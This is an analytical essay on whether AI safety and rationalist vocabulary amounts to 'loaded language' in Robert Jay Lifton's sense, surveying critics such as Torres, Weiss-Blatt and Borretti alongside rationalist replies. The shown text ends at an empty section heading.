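# The charge that AI safety vocabulary is loaded language

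## Lifton's criterion and the vocabulary it is applied to

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, including human extinction. People in the field have their own vocabulary, which includes "alignment", "existential risk", "p(doom)" and "infohazard". Some critics call this vocabulary "loaded language", by which they mean that it works like the speech of a cult and ends arguments that it ought to open.

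The specific sense of "loaded language" comes from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he studied people whom the Chinese Communists had tried to re-educate, and he listed "loading the language" among eight features of the places where this happened. The charge against AI safety relies on his passage about language, which fills less than two pages of a book of about 500. To assess the charge, it helps to know what he claimed there, what evidence he had, and what cautions he gave readers.

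### The people and the words

The charge is aimed at three overlapping groups. The rationalist community grew up around the web forum LessWrong, and its members write about reasoning, probability and AI. They coined or spread much of the vocabulary. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many rank AI among the most pressing causes. AI safety researchers do technical and policy work in universities, companies and government institutes, and many have never posted on LessWrong. A charge that fits forum slang may not fit the language of research papers, so it matters which of the two a critic means.

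Four terms recur in the dispute. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the intended goals. On narrower definitions, these are the goals of whoever builds or uses the system, while broader definitions include human values or the good of humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a loss from which humanity could never recover. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. An infohazard is true information whose spread could cause harm, such as a working recipe for a dangerous virus.

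### Forty people in Hong Kong

Lifton came to his subject as an Air Force psychiatrist, when he helped examine American prisoners of the Korean War on their release. On his way home in January 1954, he stopped in Hong Kong for what he planned as a short visit. He stayed for seventeen months and interviewed forty people who had been through what the Chinese Communists called thought reform. It combined confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past "evil", with re-education, which aimed to remake them in the Communist image.

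Twenty-five of Lifton's forty subjects were Westerners who had been held in Chinese prisons. Thirteen were missionaries, and the rest included businessmen, journalists, physicians, a sea captain and a housewife. Lifton usually met them within days of their release and typically saw each one eight or nine times, for about two hours at a time, before they sailed for Europe or America. He looked many of them up again three or four years later. The other fifteen subjects were Chinese intellectuals who had gone through thought reform in universities or "revolutionary colleges", and he followed some of them for more than a year.

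Lifton acknowledged several difficulties. He spoke no Chinese and needed an interpreter with eleven of the fifteen Chinese subjects. He also found that people used stock phrases on both sides of the border. In the first few sessions the Chinese subjects tended to offer him anti-Communist clichés, and it took weeks or months for them to describe how torn they had been.

Lifton's design has other weaknesses. Everyone he interviewed had left China, and the Chinese had often left because they reacted badly to thought reform. He had no comparison group, such as people from a strict seminary or an ordinary university. The Westerners had encountered the official language in prison, along with interrogation and sometimes sleep loss, so a reader cannot tell from their accounts which effects came from the language and which from imprisonment. Scholars later disputed how much the idea of thought reform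 explains, and the study itself contains forty long case histories but no measurement of how language affects thinking.

In Chapter 22 of the book Lifton generalised all the same. He gave the name "ideological totalism" to the meeting of an extreme ideology with equally extreme traits in the people who hold it, and he named eight themes by which one might judge any environment:

- Milieu control: the group governs what members see, hear, read and say, and in time what they say to themselves.
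- Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events and feelings so that these seem to arise spontaneously, in the service of a higher purpose.
- The demand for purity: the group divides the world into absolute good and absolute evil, and members must root out the evil in themselves.
- The cult of confession: members must lay open their thoughts and faults, and may have to own up to crimes they never committed.
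- The "sacred science": members must treat the doctrine both as a moral truth beyond question and as exact science.
- Loading the language: a jargon of stock phrases narrows what members can think and say.
- Doctrine over person: when a member's experience contradicts the doctrine, the member must reinterpret the experience.
- The dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist and who has none.

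The themes reinforce one another. A stock phrase can silence a doubter far more easily where the group also controls the news, hears everyone's confessions and can expel the doubter. Lifton meant the list to apply widely and wrote that religious, political and even scientific organisations could become totalist, so pointing out that AI safety is a research field does not answer the charge.

### What loading the language means

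The passage centres on the thought-terminating cliché. Lifton describes totalist speech as squeezing large human problems into "brief, highly reductive, definitive-sounding phrases" that are easy to memorise and say, and that become "the start and finish of any ideological analysis". The trouble comes when someone responds to a hard question with such a phrase and everyone present behaves as though the question had been answered. Brevity is a small part of the complaint, since proverbs and scientific terms are brief too.

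Lifton's example is "bourgeois mentality". In thought reform, people used the phrase to dismiss the wish to express oneself as an individual, the wish to explore other ideas, and the attempt to find balance in political judgments. One might argue for or against each of these on different grounds, but the shared label let people dismiss all three together.

Lifton also drew on Richard Weaver, an American scholar of rhetoric who wrote about "ultimate terms". A god term stands for ultimate good and a devil term for ultimate evil. In thought reform, the god terms included "progress", "liberation" and "the dialectic of history", and the devil terms included "capitalist", "imperialist" and "bourgeois". Weaver found his own examples in the everyday American talk of the early 1950s rather than in cults. People could use "progress" to recommend almost anything and "un-American" to condemn it. Finding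 a god term in someone's speech therefore proves little on its own, because most societies have a few.

Lifton goes further in describing a totalist movement's attitude to words. Its members assume that language can be "owned and operated by the Movement", which may give a word any meaning that helps the cause. The clearest case in the book is "people", which in Mao's usage covered certain classes and excluded others, such as landlords. A group of European prisoners responded by pronouncing the word in two ways, "people" and "peepul", so that they could keep using the general meaning alongside the official one. Their response shows that prisoners under heavy pressure could still notice that the authorities had redefined a word, and could work around it.

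Lifton sums up the effect on the individual as "constriction". He says a person who has only the approved phrases is "linguistically deprived", and the range of what that person can think and feel shrinks. He quotes Mr. Hu, a student from one of the revolutionary colleges, who said that after using the same pattern of words for so long "you feel chained". The language may give a feeling of insight and security at first, but unease comes later, and Lifton describes two ways of coping with it. Some people shout the jargon louder to hide their doubts and prove their loyalty, while others produce the expected clichés in public and look for better words in private.

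Lifton concedes that some people exposed to the language never feel chained, but says that it confines them anyway. If that is right, members' reports of how freely they think can support the theory but cannot count against it. The interviews could not settle whether the language limited thought, because Lifton relied on his subjects' memories and his own clinical judgment and did not test what they were able to think. For the people who lived a double life, at least, constriction looks more like a limit on what they dared to say than on what they could think.

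### Two limits that Lifton set

Anyone who applies Lifton's criterion should also apply his qualifications, the first of which is in the passage on language itself. Lifton writes that every culture and organisation has some loaded language, and that no system of belief can do without it. Such language has a social function, and he quotes the linguist Edward Sapir, for whom "He talks like us" amounts to saying "He is one of us". Totalist language is more heavily loaded, because its jargon expresses the certainties of the sacred science. AI safety researchers have in-group words and recognise one another by them, as do sailors, lawyers and Methodists, so a critic has to show something about how heavily the researchers' vocabulary is loaded.

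Lifton stated the second limit at the end of his account of the eight themes. The more clearly an environment expresses the themes, the more closely it resembles totalism, but he warned that "facile comparisons can be misleading". No environment is completely totalist, and many fairly moderate ones show some of the signs. He thought totalism more likely in the early phases of a mass movement than in the later ones, and warned that it can return after long quiet periods. He also allowed that environments that come close to totalism but keep other paths open can offer unusual intellectual and emotional depth. On this account language is one sign among eight and every sign is a matter of degree, so judging a whole movement by its vocabulary alone is the sort of comparison he warned against.

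Lifton illustrates this in the next chapter, where he begins applying the criteria to education, psychiatry, religion and politics. After he described thought reform to the teachers at an American women's college, one professor said they were doing the same thing to their own students. Another was upset and said their work was entirely different, since the college did not care what its students believed when they graduated. Lifton thought both answers too simple, because the first professor had seen a likeness and concluded that education is brainwashing, while the second had to pretend that teachers don't want to influence anyone.

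A professor of English worried that even telling students that Shakespeare is the greatest English poet, and expecting them to agree, might be a little like thought reform. His solution was to hold such beliefs with some tension, knowing that others may have opposing beliefs. Lifton saw this as a mark of good teaching, in which the teacher presents an idea forcefully and leaves each student room to form an individual relation to it. The same standard would suit a technical vocabulary. Researchers may use a word with conviction and teach it to newcomers, provided that the newcomers can still challenge it.

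### From prison cells to cults

Lifton (2019) recalls in *Losing Reality* that from the late 1970s Chapter 22 unexpectedly became "a kind of underground document" for people questioning or leaving cults. Members of groups such as the Unification Church recognised their own experience in his description of Chinese re-education. Until then he had thought of totalist political movements and inward-looking cults as separate, but these readers persuaded him that they belonged together.

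In a preface to the 1989 edition of the earlier book, Lifton reports that "deprogrammers", who try to talk recruits out of cults, were using the chapter, and that cult leaders were also studying it, ostensibly to keep their groups from falling into the patterns he had described. Former members' recognition of the themes is evidence that the themes describe something outside China, but it comes from people who had already begun to doubt or leave and were looking for an explanation.

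In *Losing Reality*, Lifton uses "cult" only for groups that meet three conditions: worship shifts from broad spiritual ideas to a charismatic guru, the group pursues something like thought reform, and the leaders exploit ordinary followers' idealism for money, sex or psychological gain. Odd language counts only as part of the second condition, so it isn't enough to make a group a cult. Lifton admits that the word has become a term of abuse and that some people prefer "new religion", but he still uses it for groups that meet all three conditions.

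In the later book, Lifton found visions of the end of the world in extremist political movements as well as in religious cults, and he thought these visions did much to drive them. This argument might seem to apply more directly to AI safety, whose community talks about extinction, but the visions he describes are of an end that purifies the world and leaves a remnant of the faithful to inherit it. He did not think that fear of extinction was a symptom of extremism. He warned for decades that nuclear weapons could destroy all human life, and in his 1989 preface he called for more awareness of the danger.

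### Three things "loaded" can mean

The word "loaded" has at least three meanings in this dispute, and evidence for one is often counted as evidence for another. In Lifton's sense, a loaded phrase closes a question within a group, with the group's authority behind it. In the everyday sense, a loaded phrase conveys approval or alarm beyond what it describes, as when opponents of an estate tax call it a "death tax". This is emotive loading, and Lifton himself uses the word this way in his preface, where he calls brainwashing "an emotionally loaded subject". The third meaning is plain jargon, the specialised vocabulary of any trade. A doctor who writes "myocardial infarction" for a heart attack uses a term that outsiders may not follow, but is not passing judgment or stopping an argument.

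Lifton's loaded language usually contains both jargon and strong feeling. He calls it "all-encompassing jargon" and also "relentlessly judging", so it is easy to confuse with either. But a loaded phrase must also bring thinking to a halt, so finding jargon or strong feeling in a text does little to show that its language is loaded in his sense.

The AI terms show that a word can be loaded in one sense but not in another. "Doom" is highly emotive, but someone with a p(doom) of 2 per cent and someone with a p(doom) of 90 per cent can both use the expression while disagreeing about nearly everything that matters, so its emotional force does not determine their estimates. "Existential risk" sounds drier and is closer to jargon. "Infohazard" is the most awkward of the four for defenders of the vocabulary, because people ordinarily use it to give a reason for not saying something. A person can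 use it to withhold instructions for making a virus from someone who would do harm with them, or to protect a doctrine from hard questions, and an observer cannot tell from the dictionary definition which of these has happened.

### Four questions to ask of a term

Lifton gives criteria for environments but no procedure for testing a single word. He did not write the four questions below, which are based on a reading of his text. Each is about whether a given term has a particular feature of totalist language that he describes.

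1. Can a speaker restate the term in other words? He describes people who fear to use any words but the correct ones, and a movement whose members behave as though they owned the language.
2. Can a speaker deny the claim that the term carries? In a totalist setting the jargon expresses the certainties of the sacred science, and the group forbids members to question its basic assumptions.
3. Does inquiry continue after someone has used the term? The thought-terminating cliché is both the start and the finish of analysis.
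4. Does the term judge more than it describes? God terms and devil terms sort things into good and evil before anyone has examined them.

"Bourgeois mentality", as the thought reformers used it, does badly on every count. One can easily restate the phrase as the wish for self-expression, the interest in other ideas and the search for balance, but then each needs its own argument and the dismissal no longer works. A student in a revolutionary college who insisted on the plainer words would also have been taking a risk.

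The student does worse if he denies that his doubts have anything to do with his class and says they simply reflect what he has seen. Lifton reports that the totalist environment had a ready explanation for such deviations, which was that they came from personal "thought problems" caused by earlier bourgeois influences. His denial then becomes another symptom of what he is denying, and he has no response left that would count in his favour.

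Once the accusation is made, nobody needs to ask whether the student's point about, say, food shortages is true. People keep talking, often for hours, but now about the student's character and what he has to confess. In other communities too, long discussion after a term appears does not by itself show that the original question stayed open.

The phrase "bourgeois mentality" also expresses far more judgment than description. "Bourgeois" named a class in Communist theory, and in the passage Lifton quotes, Mao even counted two sections of the bourgeoisie among the people, the side he approved of. But the adjective became an insult when attached to "mentality", and the student's condemnation had little to do with the facts about his class.

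The four questions are not equally important. Many useful technical terms are hard to restate briefly, which is why specialists coined them, and many honest words, such as "cruelty", carry a judgment. A term that does badly only on restatement or judgment may just be jargon or strong language. The questions about denial and continued inquiry are much closer to what Lifton meant by terminating thought, so a critic applying his criterion to "alignment" or "infohazard" needs to show that the term fails on those questions.

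The answers also depend on who is speaking and what happens to those who disagree. A historian can write about the bourgeois mentality of nineteenth-century France, a colleague can reply that no such thing existed, and the two can argue for years over the evidence in diaries and wills. Used this way, the phrase passes the tests of restatement, denial and continued inquiry, and probably the test of judgment too. Thought reformers used the same words, so the evidence has to come from how people use a term and what they do when somebody objects.

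## Who makes the charge, and who turns it back on the critics

Hardly any critics of AI safety state the charge in Lifton's terms. The clearest example is Borretti's *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (2026), which applies Lifton's phrase to "alignment", the field's best-known word. Many more people call the AI safety community a cult or a religion and mention its jargon only in passing, and others object only that its warnings are too alarming. Calling the community a cult requires evidence about its leaders, its money and how it treats people who leave, while calling a warning alarmist requires evidence that the danger is smaller than the warning suggests. Neither kind of evidence would show that a word had stopped anyone from thinking.

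### Few critics cite Lifton or Hassan

A critic could also use a ready-made test from Steven Hassan, an American writer on cults. Freedom of Mind's *BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* sets out his model, which sorts a group's methods into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. The methods include "thought-stopping" and teaching members to distrust critics and former members. No well-known critic seems to have applied the model to the rationalists or to AI safety, and it would be an imprecise test. A hostile reviewer in Bitter Winter's *The Truth, Please, About Steven Hassan. 1. The BITE Model as Pseudoscience* complains that the model's indicators are "so broad they could fit many groups". Lifton gave a similar warning about his own list.

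Rationalists have probably used Lifton more than their critics have. Years before Borretti's essay, members of LessWrong were discussing his eight themes as signs of an abusive group. They saw that a definition can take the place of an argument. If a group redefines "heresy" as irrational disagreement with its beliefs, for example, nobody has to prove that a dissenter is irrational. Other members objected that such checklists repeat old anti-cult material and are too vague to separate dangerous groups from odd ones. People in the community therefore knew Lifton's criterion, though they could still use loaded language themselves.

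The essay *AI Doomer Doublethink* draws on George Orwell, borrowing his word for holding two contradictory beliefs at once. It criticizes people who want to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues that nobody could enforce such a ban in every country or verify that it was working, and that the people who call for one stop reasoning just before they reach that difficulty. This is fairly close to Lifton's idea, since it accuses people of stopping at a convenient point. But the essay objects to a gap in a policy argument, not to any particular word, and a supporter of a ban could try to fill that gap with a plan for verification.

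### People who say "cult" or "religion"

Émile Torres is a philosopher who used to defend longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres now regards that view and several related ones as "a new, secular religion", in which people build heaven for themselves in this world. Brennan quotes the phrase in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* to dispute it. Torres worries about the content of the belief, because people who believe paradise is at stake might think that almost any means of reaching it is justified. Torres wants more concern for people alive now and supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one.

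In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen called the concern with AI risk a cult and urged companies to build AI as fast as they could. He argued that people who push for delay are responsible for the deaths of those whom AI could have fed or cured. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru count Andreessen himself among the believers in the ideology they oppose. Torres and Andreessen thus each accuse the other's side of something like religion, though Torres hopes for a halt to AI research and Andreessen wants less regulation.

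Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who has taught courses on effective altruism, wants to stop the development of superintelligence. In a speech to conservatives, he described enthusiasts for superintelligence as a "trendy millenarian cult" whose members expect it to meet all their material, social and spiritual needs. Millenarians believe that a perfect age is about to begin. The enthusiasts he named were AI developers, venture capitalists, "effective accelerationists" (who want AI development to go faster) and rationalists.

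A LessWrong member asked Miller why he had included rationalists in that sentence, when many of them oppose building superintelligence and could be allies. Miller answered that he had meant an overlap between groups and did not think all rationalists were evil. He considered himself a rationalist in many ways and credited other rationalists with central work on AI risk, but he said that many had taken "AI safety" jobs at companies without slowing those companies down. His complaint is that they have not opposed AI strongly enough, so it does not support a case against the language of AI risk.

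Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, says in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the debates of rationalists and effective altruists are "filled with jargon and concepts that are hard to explain". She offers this as a reason why reporters struggle to describe the two movements to a general audience. Arc likewise describes the prose of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, as "opaque and jargon-soaked" when explaining why he has not found a larger readership. Both complaints are that the language is hard for outsiders to follow, which could also be said of a physicist's writing. They do not show whether insiders can argue with what is written.

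Weiss-Blatt has other concerns about the community. Her essay that appears as Longterm Wiki's *The Rationality Trap* opens with the psychotic break of Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute. In the Freethink essay, she asks journalists to report who is issuing a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. She also calls some of the resulting proposals authoritarian, including shutting down open-source models and banning private commercial AI development.

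Some writers who compare AI risk to religion use the comparison to judge whether the danger is real. A piece published by the Social Science Research Council describes the predicted AI apocalypse as no different from earlier ones. Its author infers that policymakers need not worry much about the warnings, which are interesting mainly for the ancient fears behind them. This is a poor inference, because people have prophesied plagues for thousands of years, often for bad reasons, and plagues have come. The likeness is a reason to examine the believers' motives and ask for good evidence, but judging the danger still requires looking at that evidence.

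A more careful version of the comparison is about the effect of the warnings. According to Religion News Service, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think that some techno-optimists "deify AI" and that talk of extinction makes the technology seem "godlike". Some people who hear that AI could end the world then want to build it themselves, because they believe they are the right people to do it. One could check this against what the founders of AI companies have said and done, and it could be true whether or not the danger is real.

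### People who object to alarming words

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a reported threat from Sam Kirchner, a cofounder of the protest group Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. It expelled him and warned the police. In December, Weiss-Blatt presented the case as a warning about what she calls doomer rhetoric. Kirchner had believed OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth", and he had said on a podcast that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone will soon be dead.

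Kirchner's case alone cannot show how often such language leads to violence, and his own group condemned him. It does show why people worry about emotionally loaded language. But Kirchner seems to have reasoned from a belief about the near future to a conclusion about what he might do. If the belief was false, the remedy was to argue against it, since calmer words for the same belief might have led him to the same conclusion.

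Weiss-Blatt (2026) returned to the subject in a film review, *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, which accuses a documentary of absorbing the panic it should have investigated. She disputes specific claims, such as the slogan that AI is less regulated than a sandwich shop, by listing existing laws that cover AI. She also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, granted $500,000 to an organisation run by one of the film's main speakers, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. This is the closest she comes to evidence that somebody coordinates the vocabulary. However, most political campaigns pay for something similar, and a grant to agree on a public message does not show that the recipients stopped disagreeing in private.

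Sigal Samuel, a Vox journalist trained in philosophy, wants everyone in the dispute to argue better. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Samuel (2025) compares the dispute to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. She was reading Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, alongside people who expect AI to be a normal technology like electricity. Each side persuaded her while she was reading it, but she found it hard to hold both views in mind together because each seemed "so totalizing". She took this as a clue that these were whole worldviews, in which assumptions, evidence and values support one another and a faulty part is hard to spot.

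The headline accuses only the doomers, but Samuel's diagnosis applies to both camps. A Vox newsletter reposted as *The philosophy to shrimp pipeline* gives the essay a milder title, without the accusation of selling. Samuel advises taking each story apart and testing the pieces. This advice assumes that the vocabulary hasn't already made testing impossible.

In one of her interviews, Soares objected to the word "risk" because he puts the chance of catastrophe above 95 per cent. He said that nobody in a car heading for a cliff talks about "gravity risk". He has a point if his estimate is right, since "risk" can suggest something remote. But the word also allows for the view that he is wrong. Dropping it makes a disputed estimate sound like a settled fact, though Soares at least states his number, so listeners can reject it.

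In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object to the way Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the book relies on parables and vague theory where a reader would expect evidence, and they found it hard to reply to something that is "more of an extended metaphor than an argument". If they are right, changing the book's vocabulary would not fix the problem, because it runs through whole chapters.

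People inside the AI safety community also complain about its vocabulary. Some LessWrong members think that much discussion of AI risk goes wrong because suggestive terms such as "optimizer", "deception" and "goal" lead readers to imagine a humanlike schemer before anyone has shown that one exists. They want better arguments, as Samuel does, and they add that experienced researchers make this mistake less often than casual commenters do.

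Political writers use "doomer" with less interest in arguments of any kind. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, describes a fellowship programme that pays for AI journalism as an "influence operation" for the "AI panic camp". *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, in the same newsletter, ties AI doom to climate activism and to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Readers may well want to know who pays for a newspaper story, but the funding does not settle whether the story is accurate. Someone who already distrusts climate activists can learn from these pieces which side to take without learning anything about AI.

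### How the accused reply

Rationalists have replied to the cult charge at length. One prompt was a *New York Times* article by Cade Metz in which the chaplain Greg Epstein argued that the rationalist and effective altruist community is a cult. Defenders on LessWrong went through a common list of ten warning signs and found that only one applied: members often feel they are never good enough. On the other nine, they said that the community has no central leadership to obey, people who leave keep their friends, and prominent members attract constant disagreement. They also pointed out that effective altruists once ran a contest with cash prizes for the best criticism of their movement.

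The defenders asked critics to apply the same standard to everyone. They argued that a community with thousands of members and a history of about twenty years will include some crimes and abuse, so it should be compared with other groups of that size. They added that Mormons, Muslims and Marxists also have strong values and strange habits, and that few people call all of them cultists.

None of the ten signs is about language. The closest is intolerance of criticism. The essay contest is decent evidence against that, though an organisation can reward criticism of its methods more easily than criticism of its purpose. Rationalists who do mention jargon tend to say that, like their shared houses and taste for ritual, it may remind people of cults but does none of the damage cults do.

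They could also cite a custom of their own. *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* includes "rationalist Taboo" in its list of recommended norms. A speaker who follows it gives up a word and tries to explain the same thought in more concrete language. This requires speakers to restate their terms, which is the reverse of the practice Lifton described. However, a published norm shows only what a community admires, and people often break rules they admire.

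The strongest objections to the defence came in the comments on it. Several readers thought the rebuttal's thoroughness was itself suspicious. Others noted that Mormons don't believe they are in a cult either, so what insiders believe proves little. One commenter suggested that established religions win acceptance by adopting ordinary manners and taking offence at insults, while a group that argues over technical criteria seems to be looking for a loophole. Some insiders granted part of the charge, saying that the community is not a cult but has produced several, and that its members should worry more about this than about their reputation.

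Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, takes a similar view. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. The most notorious are the Zizians, whom investigators have linked to several deaths and whom Borella (2025) distinguishes from mainstream rationalists. Brennan's concession is more useful than a plain yes or no because it lets people investigate why these groups formed in this community instead of arguing about a label.

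### The case for and against "TESCREAL"

Defenders of AI safety accuse the critics of using debate-ending words too, such as "hype". Some critics who use it are openly contemptuous. Emily Bender (2025), in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, says that she and her co-host are "intentionally quite derisive". She calls a report by the AI company Google DeepMind on dangerous capabilities a "paper-shaped object", dismissing it before readers have heard what is wrong with it. But she also devoted a podcast episode to the report, so in her case the insult did not replace discussion.

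The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and others. It describes a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. This is a claim about how the models work, and evidence can count for or against it. The phrase becomes a cliché when someone uses it to dismiss a report that a model has done something dangerous, because a system could do harm whether or not it understands its words.

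The most elaborate dispute is over "TESCREAL", an acronym Torres and Gebru coined for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope that our descendants will spread through space and become new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

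Torres and Gebru made their case for the term in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They argued that the seven outlooks share people, funding and ideas, have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the attempt to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost anything a person can. They also argued that engineers cannot properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything, and should build systems with a defined purpose. The acronym is meant to show a connection that people would miss if they looked at each movement alone.

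Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats quarrel would notice that both sides believe in elections, part of a shared outlook we call "liberal democracy". Brennan thinks "TESCREALism" can similarly help a confused outsider see what the arguments in Silicon Valley take for granted.

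Brennan objects that Torres assumes everyone who takes part in a conversation believes its premises. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Torres also criticises the movements for their repellent thought experiments, such as whether to torture one person to spare a vast number of others a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that academic moral philosophy is full of such puzzles and that Torres offers little evidence that anyone has acted on these. That is a fair answer about past conduct, but it is less reassuring about the future, because Torres fears what people might do once they believe the decisive moment has come.

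Brennan thinks the real disagreement with longtermists is about facts. Someone who thinks that AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, whatever they believe about distant generations, and someone who thinks this far-fetched will worry more about the climate. If Brennan is right, tracing the worry about AI to its philosophical origins doesn't answer the main question of how likely such a catastrophe is. Torres, however, does not use the label to dismiss danger, and has written that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if".

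The acronym is a list, so it is easy to restate, and a person can deny belonging to it by naming the items they reject. It becomes a problem when a critic treats agreement with one item as proof of agreement with the other six. Someone who says that AI might be dangerous then has to answer for eugenics and space colonies before discussing the danger. Brennan's essay, which takes the term seriously enough to say where it is useful, suggests that debate is still possible even then.

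### "Doomer" under the four questions

"Doomer" most clearly describes a person who thinks AI will probably cause human extinction, such as Yudkowsky, who has put the odds at 99.5 per cent. But people also use it much more loosely. Weiss-Blatt applies it to people with a range of proposals and forecasts, and The Dossier, in a headline, applies it to the work of journalists on a fellowship. In Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau Taylor uses it for the whole movement that warned of superintelligence. When the essay appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected that talk of a single doomer movement was a rhetorical move. Anyone who spelled out what they meant by the word each time would have to say which of these people they were referring to, and some of the accusations would then fit only a few of them.

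A person can deny being a doomer by giving a low p(doom), but it is harder to deny what the word often implies, that the fear has a motive and no good reasons. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* argues that "doomers" such as Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark gained status by predicting disaster and now have to keep predicting it. On this account, persistence is a sign of self-interest. Weiss-Blatt says that doomers have moved from "existential-risk jargon" to phrases such as "national security" because these are more palatable, though she gives no example of a group that changed its wording. Together, these arguments mean that a researcher can be accused of selling doom for keeping the old vocabulary or of disguising it for changing terms. Lifton's student faced a similar trap when he denied that his doubts were bourgeois.

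Writers differ in whether they continue the inquiry. Landau Taylor goes on to claim that the warnings about superintelligence inspired the founding of OpenAI and other laboratories, which a historian could check. Samuel uses "doomers" in her headline but then explains their reasoning with some sympathy. In the Freethink essay, Weiss-Blatt pairs the word with a dismissal, calling Yudkowsky's scenarios "riddled with holes" without identifying any.

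The word "doomer" also conveys a good deal of judgment. It sounds like a temperament, as "worrier" does, and suggests gloom before the reader knows what the person has predicted or why. A writer can easily be more neutral by saying, for example, that somebody puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent. Using "doomer" when that number is available gives the reader a judgment in place of the information.

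### "Cult" under the four questions

"Cult" is easier to restate in specific terms than one might expect. Lifton set three conditions for using the word, and the defenders on LessWrong worked from ten signs. Either list divides the accusation into claims that can be true or false separately, but the accusers seldom break it down this way. William Benzon, a writer who had applied the word to belief in AI doom, had second thoughts about it. He still thinks the label is true, but he says it explains nothing. Someone who calls a movement a cult still has to find out how it recruits, who gives the orders and what happens to people who leave.

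The accusation of being a cult is hard to deny. An accused person who says nothing seems to accept it, and one who answers carefully is told that a cult would say the same. Comments on LessWrong show the problem. When a critical comment received approving votes, a member said that one would not expect this in a cult. Another replied that members might vote that way to look normal, and that moderately controlling religions also teach their evangelists to listen to doubts. The reply may be true of some religions, but if both hostility and courtesy to critics count as evidence of a cult, the community cannot clear itself by how it behaves in an argument.

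Hassan's critics have made the same complaint about his model. He applied it to Donald Trump's supporters, and *The Truth, Please, About Steven Hassan. 2. Cults, Cults Everywhere*, a review in Bitter Winter, accuses him of "recasting disagreement as evidence". An investigator can avoid this problem by asking for facts that don't depend on how the accused respond, such as financial records or former members' accounts of how the group treated them when they left.

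After someone says "cult", people keep talking, often for hundreds of comments, but they discuss the community's parties, houses and manners and stop discussing whether AI could kill anyone. That change of subject is reasonable for someone deciding whether to join, but a person deciding whether to support a law on AI needs to know about the technology, and even a cult could be right about that by luck.

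"Cult" is a term of abuse, as even Lifton conceded, so it has much in common with the language he condemned. The same is true of "doomer" at its worst. But most of these critics lack the power that backed the jargon in a revolutionary college. A rationalist who is told she belongs to a cult can write a long reply, call the critic a bigot, and keep her job and her friends. Such a label would put more pressure on someone who depends on the people using it, such as a junior employee at an AI company whose managers call anyone with safety concerns a doomer.

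## Whether "alignment" settles objections by definition

People who call AI safety a cult seldom examine its words one at a time, but Fernando Borretti does so with "alignment" in *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche*, published on 18 August 2026. He accuses people in the field of setting objections aside solely because the word's meaning excludes them. These objections are mostly political, such as those about who will hold power once machines are cleverer than people.

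### Borretti's argument

His essay is short and informal, but one can set out the argument in four steps.

1. Many people who build AI or work on its safety hope for the same future, in which researchers solve alignment, someone builds a superintelligence, and it runs the world for everyone's benefit.
2. When a critic points to something bad about that future, its defenders can reply that an AI which allowed this would not really be aligned.
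3. The same reply works against every objection, so nothing can ever count against the plan.
4. A concept that proves every welcome conclusion and refutes every unwelcome one is suspect. It is probably incoherent, and people believe in it because they want to.

Borretti gives two examples of the reply. In the first, someone asks whether humans would be powerless beside such machines and is told that an aligned AI would care about human agency, so powerlessness would be a failure of alignment. In the second, someone asks what happens to democracy when the state no longer needs human labour and is told that the AIs will be in control and, since they are aligned, nothing bad will happen. Borretti compares this to solving all political problems by finding the right dictator, who would choose the right successor, and so on forever. People would laugh at that proposal, because finding the right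 dictator is the whole difficulty.

The first step is a factual claim, and he offers little evidence for it. He attributes this ideology to tens of thousands of the world's most influential people without naming any of them. He infers some of their politics from their taste for Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines run a society of idle humans, though plenty of readers enjoy the novels without wanting to live in such a society. The two exchanges are his own paraphrases, and they show how a person could misuse the word but not how often anyone does.

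The fourth step goes too far. Suppose a doctor defines "a healthy diet" as whatever diet keeps people healthy. Then nobody on a healthy diet gets scurvy, and no evidence could refute this. The definition is coherent, but it doesn't tell a sailor what food to pack. Defining "aligned" as "produces a good future" is also coherent, but it doesn't tell anyone how to build such a machine or whether they can.

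### One question under two definitions

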